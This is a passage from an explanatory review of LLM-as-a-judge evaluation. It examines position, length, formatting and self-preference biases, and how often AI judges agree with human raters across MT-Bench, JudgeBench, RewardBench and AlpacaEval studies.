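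The most extreme recent claim, that most judges chose the first slot every time, was an error. It appeared in the first version of *JudgeSense*, which Soumik cites for it and which Bellibatlu and colleagues later withdrew. That version always showed the correct reply first, so a perfect judge would have produced the same result. In the corrected benchmark, each correct reply appears once in each slot, and the median judge chose the first slot in 51.8% of verdicts on one task and 50.4% on the other. Rates ranged from 4.5% to 60%, and the lowest came from a Claude Sonnet model that gave unreadable output 43% of the time. These win rates don't measure how often judges changed their choice of reply when the order was swapped.

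The standard loading program for RewardBench, another set of reply pairs for testing judges, also always put the better reply first. Every human label was therefore "A", which makes Cohen's kappa 0 for every judge, good or bad. Norman and colleagues fixed this by randomising the order.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how position bias is measured. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no preference between Soumik's identical replies, but it changed its verdict on 12% of MT-Bench pairs and 22% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the replies was swapped.

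Position bias also depends on how hard the items are for the judge. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate more than tripled from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's tripled. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. JudgeBench is not especially hard for these two models, which usually identify the correct reply, whereas many MT-Bench pairs are a matter of taste.

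Small models tend to be less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen 3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. A judge answering at random would be inconsistent on 50% of pairs, or 67% if it chose evenly among the two replies and a tie. Llama 3 8B exceeded both rates, so it must have been following the order of the replies.

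A judge that looks balanced on one task can be heavily biased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a win-rate bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare news summaries in both orders, the order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second slot both times on 794 of them and the first slot both times on one. On the same data, order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on only 142 pairs. It favored the second slot on 68 of them and the first on 38.

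### Repeatable but biased

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most repeatable judges in Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, and they also had the highest win-rate biases. A judge can be both repeatable and biased because a repeatability test keeps the replies in the same order. A program that always chose the first reply would pick the same reply on every repeat, but it would pick the other one whenever the order was swapped.

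The evidence of position bias is stronger for Qwen than for Gemini. Qwen also had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench and the second highest on JudgeBench. Gemini's flip rates were only slightly above average, so the evidence that it is biased is mostly a win-rate figure that ties may have inflated.

If a judge is less repeatable, developers can first subtract the changes in its judgments that occur without a swap. Bellibatlu and colleagues made the same kind of correction when they tested rewording.

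### Possible causes

Some explanations attribute position bias to how language models process text. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025), which is about language models in general, lists three features: each token can draw only on the tokens before it, models give disproportionate attention to the first few tokens, and most models build the distance between tokens into their calculations. These features make some effect of position plausible, but they don't explain why one judge favours the first slot and another the second. Zheng and colleagues suspected the training data as well as the way models process text, but they tested neither explanation.

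The layout of the prompt has better experimental support. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. Each summary was about a tenth of the length of its article, so that judges couldn't simply pick a much longer one. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders, with the article before the summaries and again with it after them, and had to name a winner. The last column of the table applies the formula for win-rate bias to the results.

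| Judge | Article placed | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Flip rate | Win-rate bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 0.256 |
| | after | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 0.092 |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 0.033 |
| | after | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 0.128 |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 0.019 |
| | after | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 0.159 |
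| GPT-OSS-120B | before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 0.067 |
| | after | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 0.005 |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first slot when the article came first and the second slot when it came last, which a fixed preference for one slot can't explain. But the study covers only four judges and one task, and for GPT-OSS-120B the difference between the slots was just one percentage point when the article came last. That judge is also a real example of cancellation, with a flip rate of 23.7% but a win-rate bias of almost 0.

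GPT-4o-mini's preferred position also differs between studies. It favoured the reply shown second in both of Zarei and colleagues' layouts and in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* it chose the first reply in most of its repeated verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

Apparent position bias can partly be a bias toward a label. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, and it now favoured the second slot more often than the first. Much of its apparent position bias had been a bias toward the name "Assistant A". Renaming hardly affected GPT-4. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same difficulty with multiple-choice questions. Some models tended to avoid option D, but moving an answer also changes its letter, so the test can't separate the effect of position from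 the effect of the letter.

Judges also seem to rely on position when neither reply is clearly better. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 flipped more often when its scores for the two replies were close, which fits the 2023 results for chatbots of similar ability. A later study by Shi and colleagues, summarised by Bellibatlu and colleagues, found the same pattern across 12 judges and more than 100,000 verdicts. However, similar wording was not enough to predict a flip in the *Guardian* data, where the average cosine similarity between the two summaries was 0.876 on pairs that flipped and 0.868 on pairs that didn't. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because two summaries may use similar words and still differ in quality.

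The evidence on whether reasoning reduces position bias is mixed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bias was worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and nearly disappeared when models wrote a long chain of reasoning first, but it tested general tasks, not judging. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested judges and found that step-by-step reasoning before a pairwise verdict led to more cases in which swapping the order changed the result drastically, even where it reduced the average change. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off or limited it where they could, so their figures may not apply to the same models with full reasoning.

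### Judging both orders

The usual remedy is to call the judge twice, swapping the order of the replies the second time, and to declare a winner only if the same reply wins both times. Any disagreement counts as a tie. This doubles the number of calls and can't correct a mistake the judge makes in both orders.

Whether judging each pair in both orders improves the score depends on how the test treats ties. Suppose one reply is better in each of 100 pairs. The judge picks the better reply in both orders on 70 pairs, picks the worse one in both orders on 10, and changes its choice on 20. In either order alone, it gets about half of those 20 right by chance, so its accuracy is about 80%. When the 20 are scored as ties, they all count as wrong because every pair has a better reply, and accuracy falls to 70%, a loss of half the flip rate. But the judge is right on 70 of the 80 pairs where it still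 names a winner, or 87.5%, so the verdicts it does give are more reliable.

In LLMBar, a test of this kind, one reply in each pair is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. MT-Bench includes pairs that people rated as ties, so a tie can be the right answer there. Soumik tried swapping the order of the replies in 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label.

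| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Every judge gained a little on MT-Bench and lost between 1.5 and 11.1 points on LLMBar. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant, and only before correction for the number of comparisons. The losses of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remained significant after correction. Soumik advises against swapping on tests like LLMBar, but the tie rule would produce these losses even if swapping did not make the judge's verdicts worse. If each reply received half a win when the judge flipped, the expected accuracy would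 equal the average accuracy across the two orders, which is 80% in the example.

If the judge gives scores, developers can average them over both orders and avoid most ties. Suppose reply X gets 9 and Y gets 6 when X comes first, and X gets 7 and Y gets 8 when Y comes first. The verdict flips, but X still wins on average, 8 to 7. Wang and colleagues tested this method with six calls per pair. GPT-4's accuracy against human labels was 62.5% with three calls in each order and 60.9% with all six in one order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 58.7% and 55.6%. Both differences favour using both orders, but with only 80 questions they could easily be due to chance.

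Showing each pair only once, in random order, takes fewer judgments. Zheng and colleagues suggest this for large tests, where each chatbot gets the favoured slot about equally often. Single verdicts are still unreliable, and the gap between the chatbots' win rates shrinks. Suppose one chatbot would win 70% of comparisons on quality alone, but the judge chooses by slot in 40% of them. Its expected win rate is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%.

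Judges that are allowed to call a tie still need to see each pair in both orders. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to the prompt for overall quality, verdicts became less consistent across the two orders in six of the eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's inconsistency rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. It now reversed its choice on only 12.8% of pairs, but on another 26.4% it named a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", yet its inconsistency with the article first rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so adding the option changed its other verdicts. Adding a written analysis of each summary on separate criteria helped, but the judges then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, mostly because they called so many ties.

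Scoring one reply at a time removes the other reply from the prompt, but the order of the possible scores can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a rubric as a multiple-choice question, in which the judge picks the description that fits the reply. All six judges in the study showed some bias towards certain positions in the list. The study detected this by rearranging the list so that each score appeared equally often in every position. For the shop, that would mean listing "FAIL" before "PASS" in half of the calls.

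## Preference for length, formatting and the judge's own style

Moving a reply to another slot doesn't change its quality, so researchers can detect position bias by swapping the order. Length is harder to test because longer replies are often better. The shop's long paragraph mentions the receipt and the prepaid label, which "30 days" leaves out, and a judge could reasonably prefer it for that. Verbosity bias is a preference for the longer reply when the extra length adds nothing, so a test for it has to hold quality fixed. So do tests for style bias, a preference for formatting such as headings and bullet points, and for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour replies from its own model or model family.

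*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues) splits a judge's win rates into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the reply. In the experiments, length affected the verdict by changing the information mass, which suggests that judges often reward the extra content in a long reply rather than its length.

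Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of length in four ways.

| Method | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Padded copy | A reply and a longer version with no new information | The padding may make the reply clearer or worse |
| Shortened copy | A complete reply and a version with the end cut off | A judge that always picks the longer reply gets every pair right |
| Correlation | Length differences and verdicts on ordinary pairs | Length and quality vary together |
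| Regression | Actual verdicts and those predicted for replies of equal length | It can remove credit for useful content |

### Padded and shortened copies

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the numbered lists in 23 MT-Bench answers without adding information, then put each new list before the original, so five items became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases (21 of 23), while GPT-4 did so in 8.7% (2 of 23). GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 had rated identical answers as a tie, so they could recognise exact copies but usually missed repetition when it was reworded.

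Soumik built a set of 375 reply pairs to measure several biases separately. It has 50 padded pairs, 25 shortened ones, 100 for formatting, 50 with identical replies and 150 for self-preference. For the padded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions, then expanded each answer without adding facts. The originals average 64 words and the expanded versions 178. The score for these pairs is the share where the judge picks the longer reply minus the share where it picks the shorter one. For example, 32 verdicts for the longer reply, 10 for the shorter and 8 ties give +0.44.

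For the shortened pairs, Soumik cut complete answers from an average of 485 words to 182. The table shows the results for both kinds of pair, with those from the plain prompt in the last column.

| Judge | Padded pairs, plain prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning, a rubric and both orders | Chose the complete reply over the shortened one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
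| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

The shortened pairs are weak evidence about Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that simply picked the longer reply would also score 100%. With the plain prompt, however, GPT-4o and Claude did not favour padding but nearly always chose the complete reply, so they seem to distinguish extra length from extra content.

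The evidence that Claude prefers brevity is weak. Its score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could be chance unless most of its verdicts were ties. The score turned positive with both of the other prompts, and GPT-4o's rose even more. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead the judge to see the longer reply as more thorough. The rubric also includes completeness and depth of reasoning, which a padded reply can appear to have.

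Another flaw is that in 16 of the 50 pairs, Gemini's supposedly padded version was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in them, picking the longer reply meant picking the original. Soumik also writes in one passage that all the judges preferred concise replies, but the paper's results contradict this. The passage seems to be left over from an earlier analysis that confused the longer reply with the reply in the first slot.

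### Correlations close to zero

Norman and colleagues looked for verbosity bias in the ordinary chatbot replies of MT-Bench. For each judge, they calculated the Pearson correlation between its verdicts and the length of reply A minus the length of reply B. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that verbosity bias need no longer be a main concern with standard pairwise prompts. They warn that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring the bias.

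Soumik's five judges are all among the 21.

| Judge | Preference for the longer reply, Soumik's padded pairs | Length correlation, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

A correlation can detect even a modest preference for length if the calculation is right. Suppose a judge decides one pair in ten by length alone and its other verdicts are unrelated to length. If the length differences follow a bell curve, the correlation will be about 0.08, nearly eight times the highest value that Norman and colleagues found.

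If the shorter replies in MT-Bench were usually better, their quality could hide a preference for longer ones, but it would have to cancel that preference almost exactly for every judge. The judges also agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the pairs that people didn't rate as ties. If people preferred longer replies even slightly, the judges' verdicts should show some of that preference too. Norman and colleagues don't give the correlation for the human votes, so readers can't check whether people did.

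The values are also smaller than chance would usually produce. With 2,391 pairs in both orders, a judge with no preference would typically have a value about 0.014 away from zero, yet 17 of the 21 values are below 0.005. This is surprising even though the judges' results aren't independent, since they all saw the same pairs.

A mistake in handling the swapped order would explain them. Suppose a judge compares replies of 178 and 64 words and picks the longer one in both orders.

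| Order | Verdict (+1 if the first slot wins) | Length difference, recalculated after the swap | Length difference, left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reply first | +1 | +114 | +114 |
| Longer reply second | −1 | −114 | +114 |

If the program recalculates the length difference, the difference always has the same sign as the verdict, and the correlation is strongly positive. If the program leaves the difference unchanged, the two rows for each consistent pair cancel out, however much the judge likes long replies, and only ties and pairs with changed verdicts can move the correlation away from zero. The paper doesn't explain how it codes swapped verdicts, so this error is only a possible explanation. Until someone recalculates the correlations, they are poor evidence that verbosity bias has disappeared, and Soumik's small test is the better guide for these five judges.

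### The length-controlled win rate

Norman and colleagues cite earlier work on AlpacaEval for their measure, but that work used a regression. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what a chatbot's win rate would be if its replies were as long as its opponent's.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the chatbot's reply with a baseline reply, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the chatbot's reply is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Asking a chatbot for more detail was enough to raise its win rate. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50% against its own baseline replies, 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

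Dubois and colleagues first model the probability that the chatbot wins on instruction x:

P(win) = logistic(a + φ × tanh(d / s) + g), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

- a is the difference in general strength between the chatbot and the baseline.
- d is the length of the chatbot's reply minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences.
- φ measures how strongly the chatbot's length affects the verdict.
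- g adjusts for the instruction. It is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline multiplied by a number that depends on the chatbot.

The function tanh levels off, so each extra word counts for less. One standard deviation of extra length gives 0.76, and two give 0.96.

Dubois and colleagues then fit the model to the judge's verdicts. They estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the chatbots together and fit the other terms separately for each chatbot, so adding a new chatbot doesn't change the old scores.

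They then set d to 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears, and the average over all instructions is the length-controlled win rate:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic(a + g)

Suppose that on one instruction a is −0.5, g is 0.2, φ is 1 and the chatbot's reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted chance of the chatbot winning is logistic(−0.5 + 0.76 + 0.2) = logistic(0.46), or 61%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.3), or 43%, so the chatbot is predicted to win only because its reply is longer.

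The corrected figure can still be read as a win rate. A chatbot compared with itself gets 50%, and if one chatbot gets 60% against a second, the second gets 40%. The table shows how the correction changes the effect of asking for shorter or longer replies.

In each cell, the raw win rate comes first and the length-controlled one second.

| Model | Concise replies | Standard replies | Detailed replies |
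|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

Even after the correction, Claude 2.1 scored 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one. The correction may not have removed all of the bias, or the detailed replies may have been better.

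Across 38 models, the correction raised the Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while a fine-tuned Mistral model with replies more than twice as long fell eight.

Developers can exploit the correction too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except where a reply was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the replies' short length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% before correction to 25.9% after it. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates for replies longer and shorter than the baseline's, was far easier to exploit, and the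 same method raised its score by 40.8 points.

Agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't prove that the correction removed only bias, because the site's users also reward length. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added style terms to the regression that turns users' votes into a ranking. The terms cover length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each term is the difference between the two replies divided by their total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

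Li and colleagues point out that length may still be a proxy for quality. A worked explanation makes a reply to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression can attribute some of that improvement to length. If the best shop chatbot's replies were longer because they mentioned the receipt, a length-controlled score could penalise it for including that useful detail.

### The same content in markdown and plain prose

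Markdown is a set of symbols that mark headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik tested its effect with 50 pairs, each with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Two people also chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs.

| | Score on all pairs | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
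|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | | 57% | 43% |

Counting ties makes Llama look closer to the two people than it is, because it called a tie on about a quarter of the pairs and almost never chose prose. With ties excluded, Llama chose markdown about 96% of the time. GPT-4o chose it about 57% of the time, the same as the people.

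The human sample is only 60 choices by two annotators, one of whom was Soumik. One annotator chose markdown on 63% of the pairs and the other on 50%, and they agreed on only 53%, about what chance would produce. Soumik excluded a third person, who had picked "Response 1" every time. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which accounts for chance in the 60 choices but not for how these two people differ from other readers. Even so, four of the judges had a clear preference, while the two annotators had almost none.

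The preference also varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time on maths questions, but on creative writing their scores fell to +0.25 and 0, and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case part of the preference isn't a bias. Each of these figures comes from only ten questions, and the paper doesn't break down the human choices by topic.

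Whether formatting helps also depends on where people read the reply. If the shop's chat window can't display markdown, customers will see asterisks and number signs, and a judge that rewards markdown will favour the less readable chatbot.

### Self-preference and real quality

A judge that prefers its own replies may be biased, or its replies may be better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers considered their data too limited to determine whether the judges were biased towards their own replies. They also saw no easy way to rewrite a reply in another model's style without changing its quality.

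Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models could recognise their own text, and that those better at recognising it favoured it more. A judge may favour its own replies because it identifies them as its own, or because they are familiar. A language model gives a high probability to text like its own, so if it rates probable text more highly, it will favour its own replies even without identifying them. It should then also favour similar replies from other models. The link between recognition and preference fits either explanation, since a distinctive style could make a model's text both easier to recognise and more familiar.

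Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where a computer can check which reply is right. Eleven judges compared their own replies with those of seven other models, in both orders. To separate bias from quality, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one reply was correct and calculated two figures:

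- justified share = correct choices of its own reply / all choices of its own reply
- harmful rate = choices of its own wrong reply / all pairs in which its own reply was wrong

On the maths problems, Qwen 2.5 72B had a justified share of 96.6% but a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be high because the model's own reply was rarely the wrong one. Suppose its reply is correct in 960 of 1,000 pairs and wrong in the other 40. If it picks its own reply in 950 of the 960 and 34 of the 40, its harmful rate is 34 out of 40, or 85%, and its justified share is 950 out of 984, or 96.5%.

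Stronger models were better judges overall, but when their own reply was wrong and the other model's was right, they tended to favour their own more often than weaker models did. This pattern was clear for maths and factual questions and weaker for programming. Judges made this error less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

A high harmful rate doesn't necessarily mean that a judge prefers its own work. A judge that gets a maths problem wrong may also vote for the same wrong answer when another model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing how a judge votes on its own replies with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, but these accounted for 89.6% of the total effect, so the examples that dropped out were mostly small.

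### Self-preference on open-ended questions

Open-ended replies can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers need another measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies self-preference on open-ended tasks and looks at response style and training data as possible ways to reduce it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares replies of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

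Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from the other models, judging each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by other models. They also measured how often each judge picked the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Self-preference | Correct on clear pairs |
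|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models'. Stronger judges were not consistently less biased. The five judges in the table are almost equally good at clear pairs, but they range from strongly favouring their own answers to strongly favouring other models'. Some of the negative results outside the table mean little, because judges such as Kimi-K2-Thinking picked the better answer in a clear pair only about half the time.

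The baseline can't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long or formatted answers, though Yang and colleagues intended it to. For each pair of answers by two other models, they name one answer as the target and count how often the judge picks it in both orders. Their definition counts every pair twice, once with each answer as the target. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders therefore picks the target in one of the two counts, whatever its tastes, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent.

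Suppose a perfectly consistent judge always prefers bullet points and splits its choices evenly when both answers have them or neither does. If all of its own answers have bullet points and half of the other models' answers do, it will choose its own answer 75% of the time. Against a baseline of 50%, its self-preference is +0.25, even though it would favour any other model's bullet points in the same way. The results therefore show which judges favour answers like their own, but not whether authorship is the reason.

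The test of equal quality is also rough. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when scoring the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. If they overrated Claude's answers, the supposedly equal answers from other models would be better, and an unbiased Claude judge would choose them. That could account for some of Claude's negative score. In a check on difficult cases, the method's results on whether two answers were equally good matched the judgments of three human experts for 79.8% of pairs.

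Self-preference doesn't always change a ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three produced the same order. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while the other two judges gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. But it also gave the other models higher win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did, and it still ranked itself third.

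## How often LLM judges agree with human raters

The claim that LLM judges agree with people "over 80%" of the time comes from the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench. The figure is correct for the comparisons it includes, but it excludes about a third of the total. On other tasks, agreement ranges from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

### The origin of "over 80%"

Zheng and colleagues had six chatbots answer MT-Bench's 80 two-turn questions. The weakest was LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot, and the strongest was GPT-4. The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who each judged pairs of replies to at least 20 questions. These raters received almost the same instructions as the LLM judges and cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

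| Raters compared | First turn, without ties | First turn, with ties | Second turn, without ties | Second turn, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 85% | 66% | 85% | 66% |
| GPT-4 (pointwise) and a person | 85% | 60% | 84% | 59% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% | 82% | 67% |

The figures without ties exclude every comparison in which either rater called a tie. This reduces the first-turn comparisons between pairwise GPT-4 and people from 1,343 to 859. The reported figures imply that when at least one of the two called a tie, both did only about a third of the time. When two people were compared, the rate was just over a quarter.

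Leaving out ties also hides position bias. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a changed verdict as a tie, so the 85% covers only pairs on which GPT-4 was consistent. Claude-v1, the most position-biased of the 2023 judges, also agreed with people 85% of the time without ties, but that figure leaves out more than half of its comparisons. With ties included, its agreement was 54%.

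Excluding ties also raised agreement and narrowed the gap between the two judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 matched users' votes 64% of the time with ties included and 87% without them, while GPT-3.5 matched them 54% and 83% of the time.

The voting page could have raised GPT-4's agreement with human raters. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the page showed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The paper doesn't specify whether the agreement figures use the original votes or the changed ones.

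### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

An LLM judge can agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B on a pair of replies. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, so agreement among the people is 1/3. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 2/3.

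Suppose a share p of people prefer reply A, where p is more than half. Two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person with probability p. If p is 0.9, two people agree 82% of the time and the judge agrees with a person 90% of the time. The judge's rate is higher because it never picks the less popular reply, even though it may have no information that people lack.

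The limit for a judge is therefore how often one person agrees with the majority. On the first turn, Zheng and colleagues found this to be 90% without ties and 81% with them, and GPT-4 was below both limits, at 85% and 66%. These limits are slightly too high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. If each pair had only two voters and a disagreement counted as half a match, the limit would be (1 + 0.81) / 2, or 90.5%, which is very close to the published 90%.

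GPT-4's lead over people is also uncertain. If the votes are independent, the four-point difference between 85% and 81% has a margin of error of about four points. On the second turn, with ties included, people agreed with each other slightly more than with GPT-4. The results support the conclusion that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as another person would, but not that it was the better rater.

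### Twenty-one judges in 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. Each judge ran at temperature 0. The table gives percent agreement, then Cohen's kappa, for seven of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
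|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% / 0.511 | 96.4% / 0.841 | 95.6% / 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% / 0.489 | 95.6% / 0.875 | 94.3% / 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% / 0.465 | 66.4% / 0.283 | 89.2% / 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% / 0.457 | 81.2% / 0.606 | 94.0% / 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% / 0.451 | 66.7% / 0.309 | 88.3% / 0.745 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% / 0.430 | 86.8% / 0.715 | 92.0% / 0.834 |
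| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% / 0.376 | 69.6% / 0.372 | 90.1% / 0.798 |

On MT-Bench, agreement ranged from 78.8% to 85.1% across all 21 judges, and kappa from 0.376 to 0.511. The best judge barely exceeded the 85% that GPT-4 reached in 2023. Judges have improved a great deal since then, but MT-Bench scores hardly reflect this because the human votes are inconsistent. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on MT-Bench but by almost 0.3 on JudgeBench.

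JudgeBench separates the judges much better, with kappas from 0.271 to 0.875. Its labels record which reply is correct, so a judge can improve until it makes no mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where it chose the right reply in only two thirds of pairs. MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may therefore be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

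### Why 85% agreement came with a kappa of 0.48

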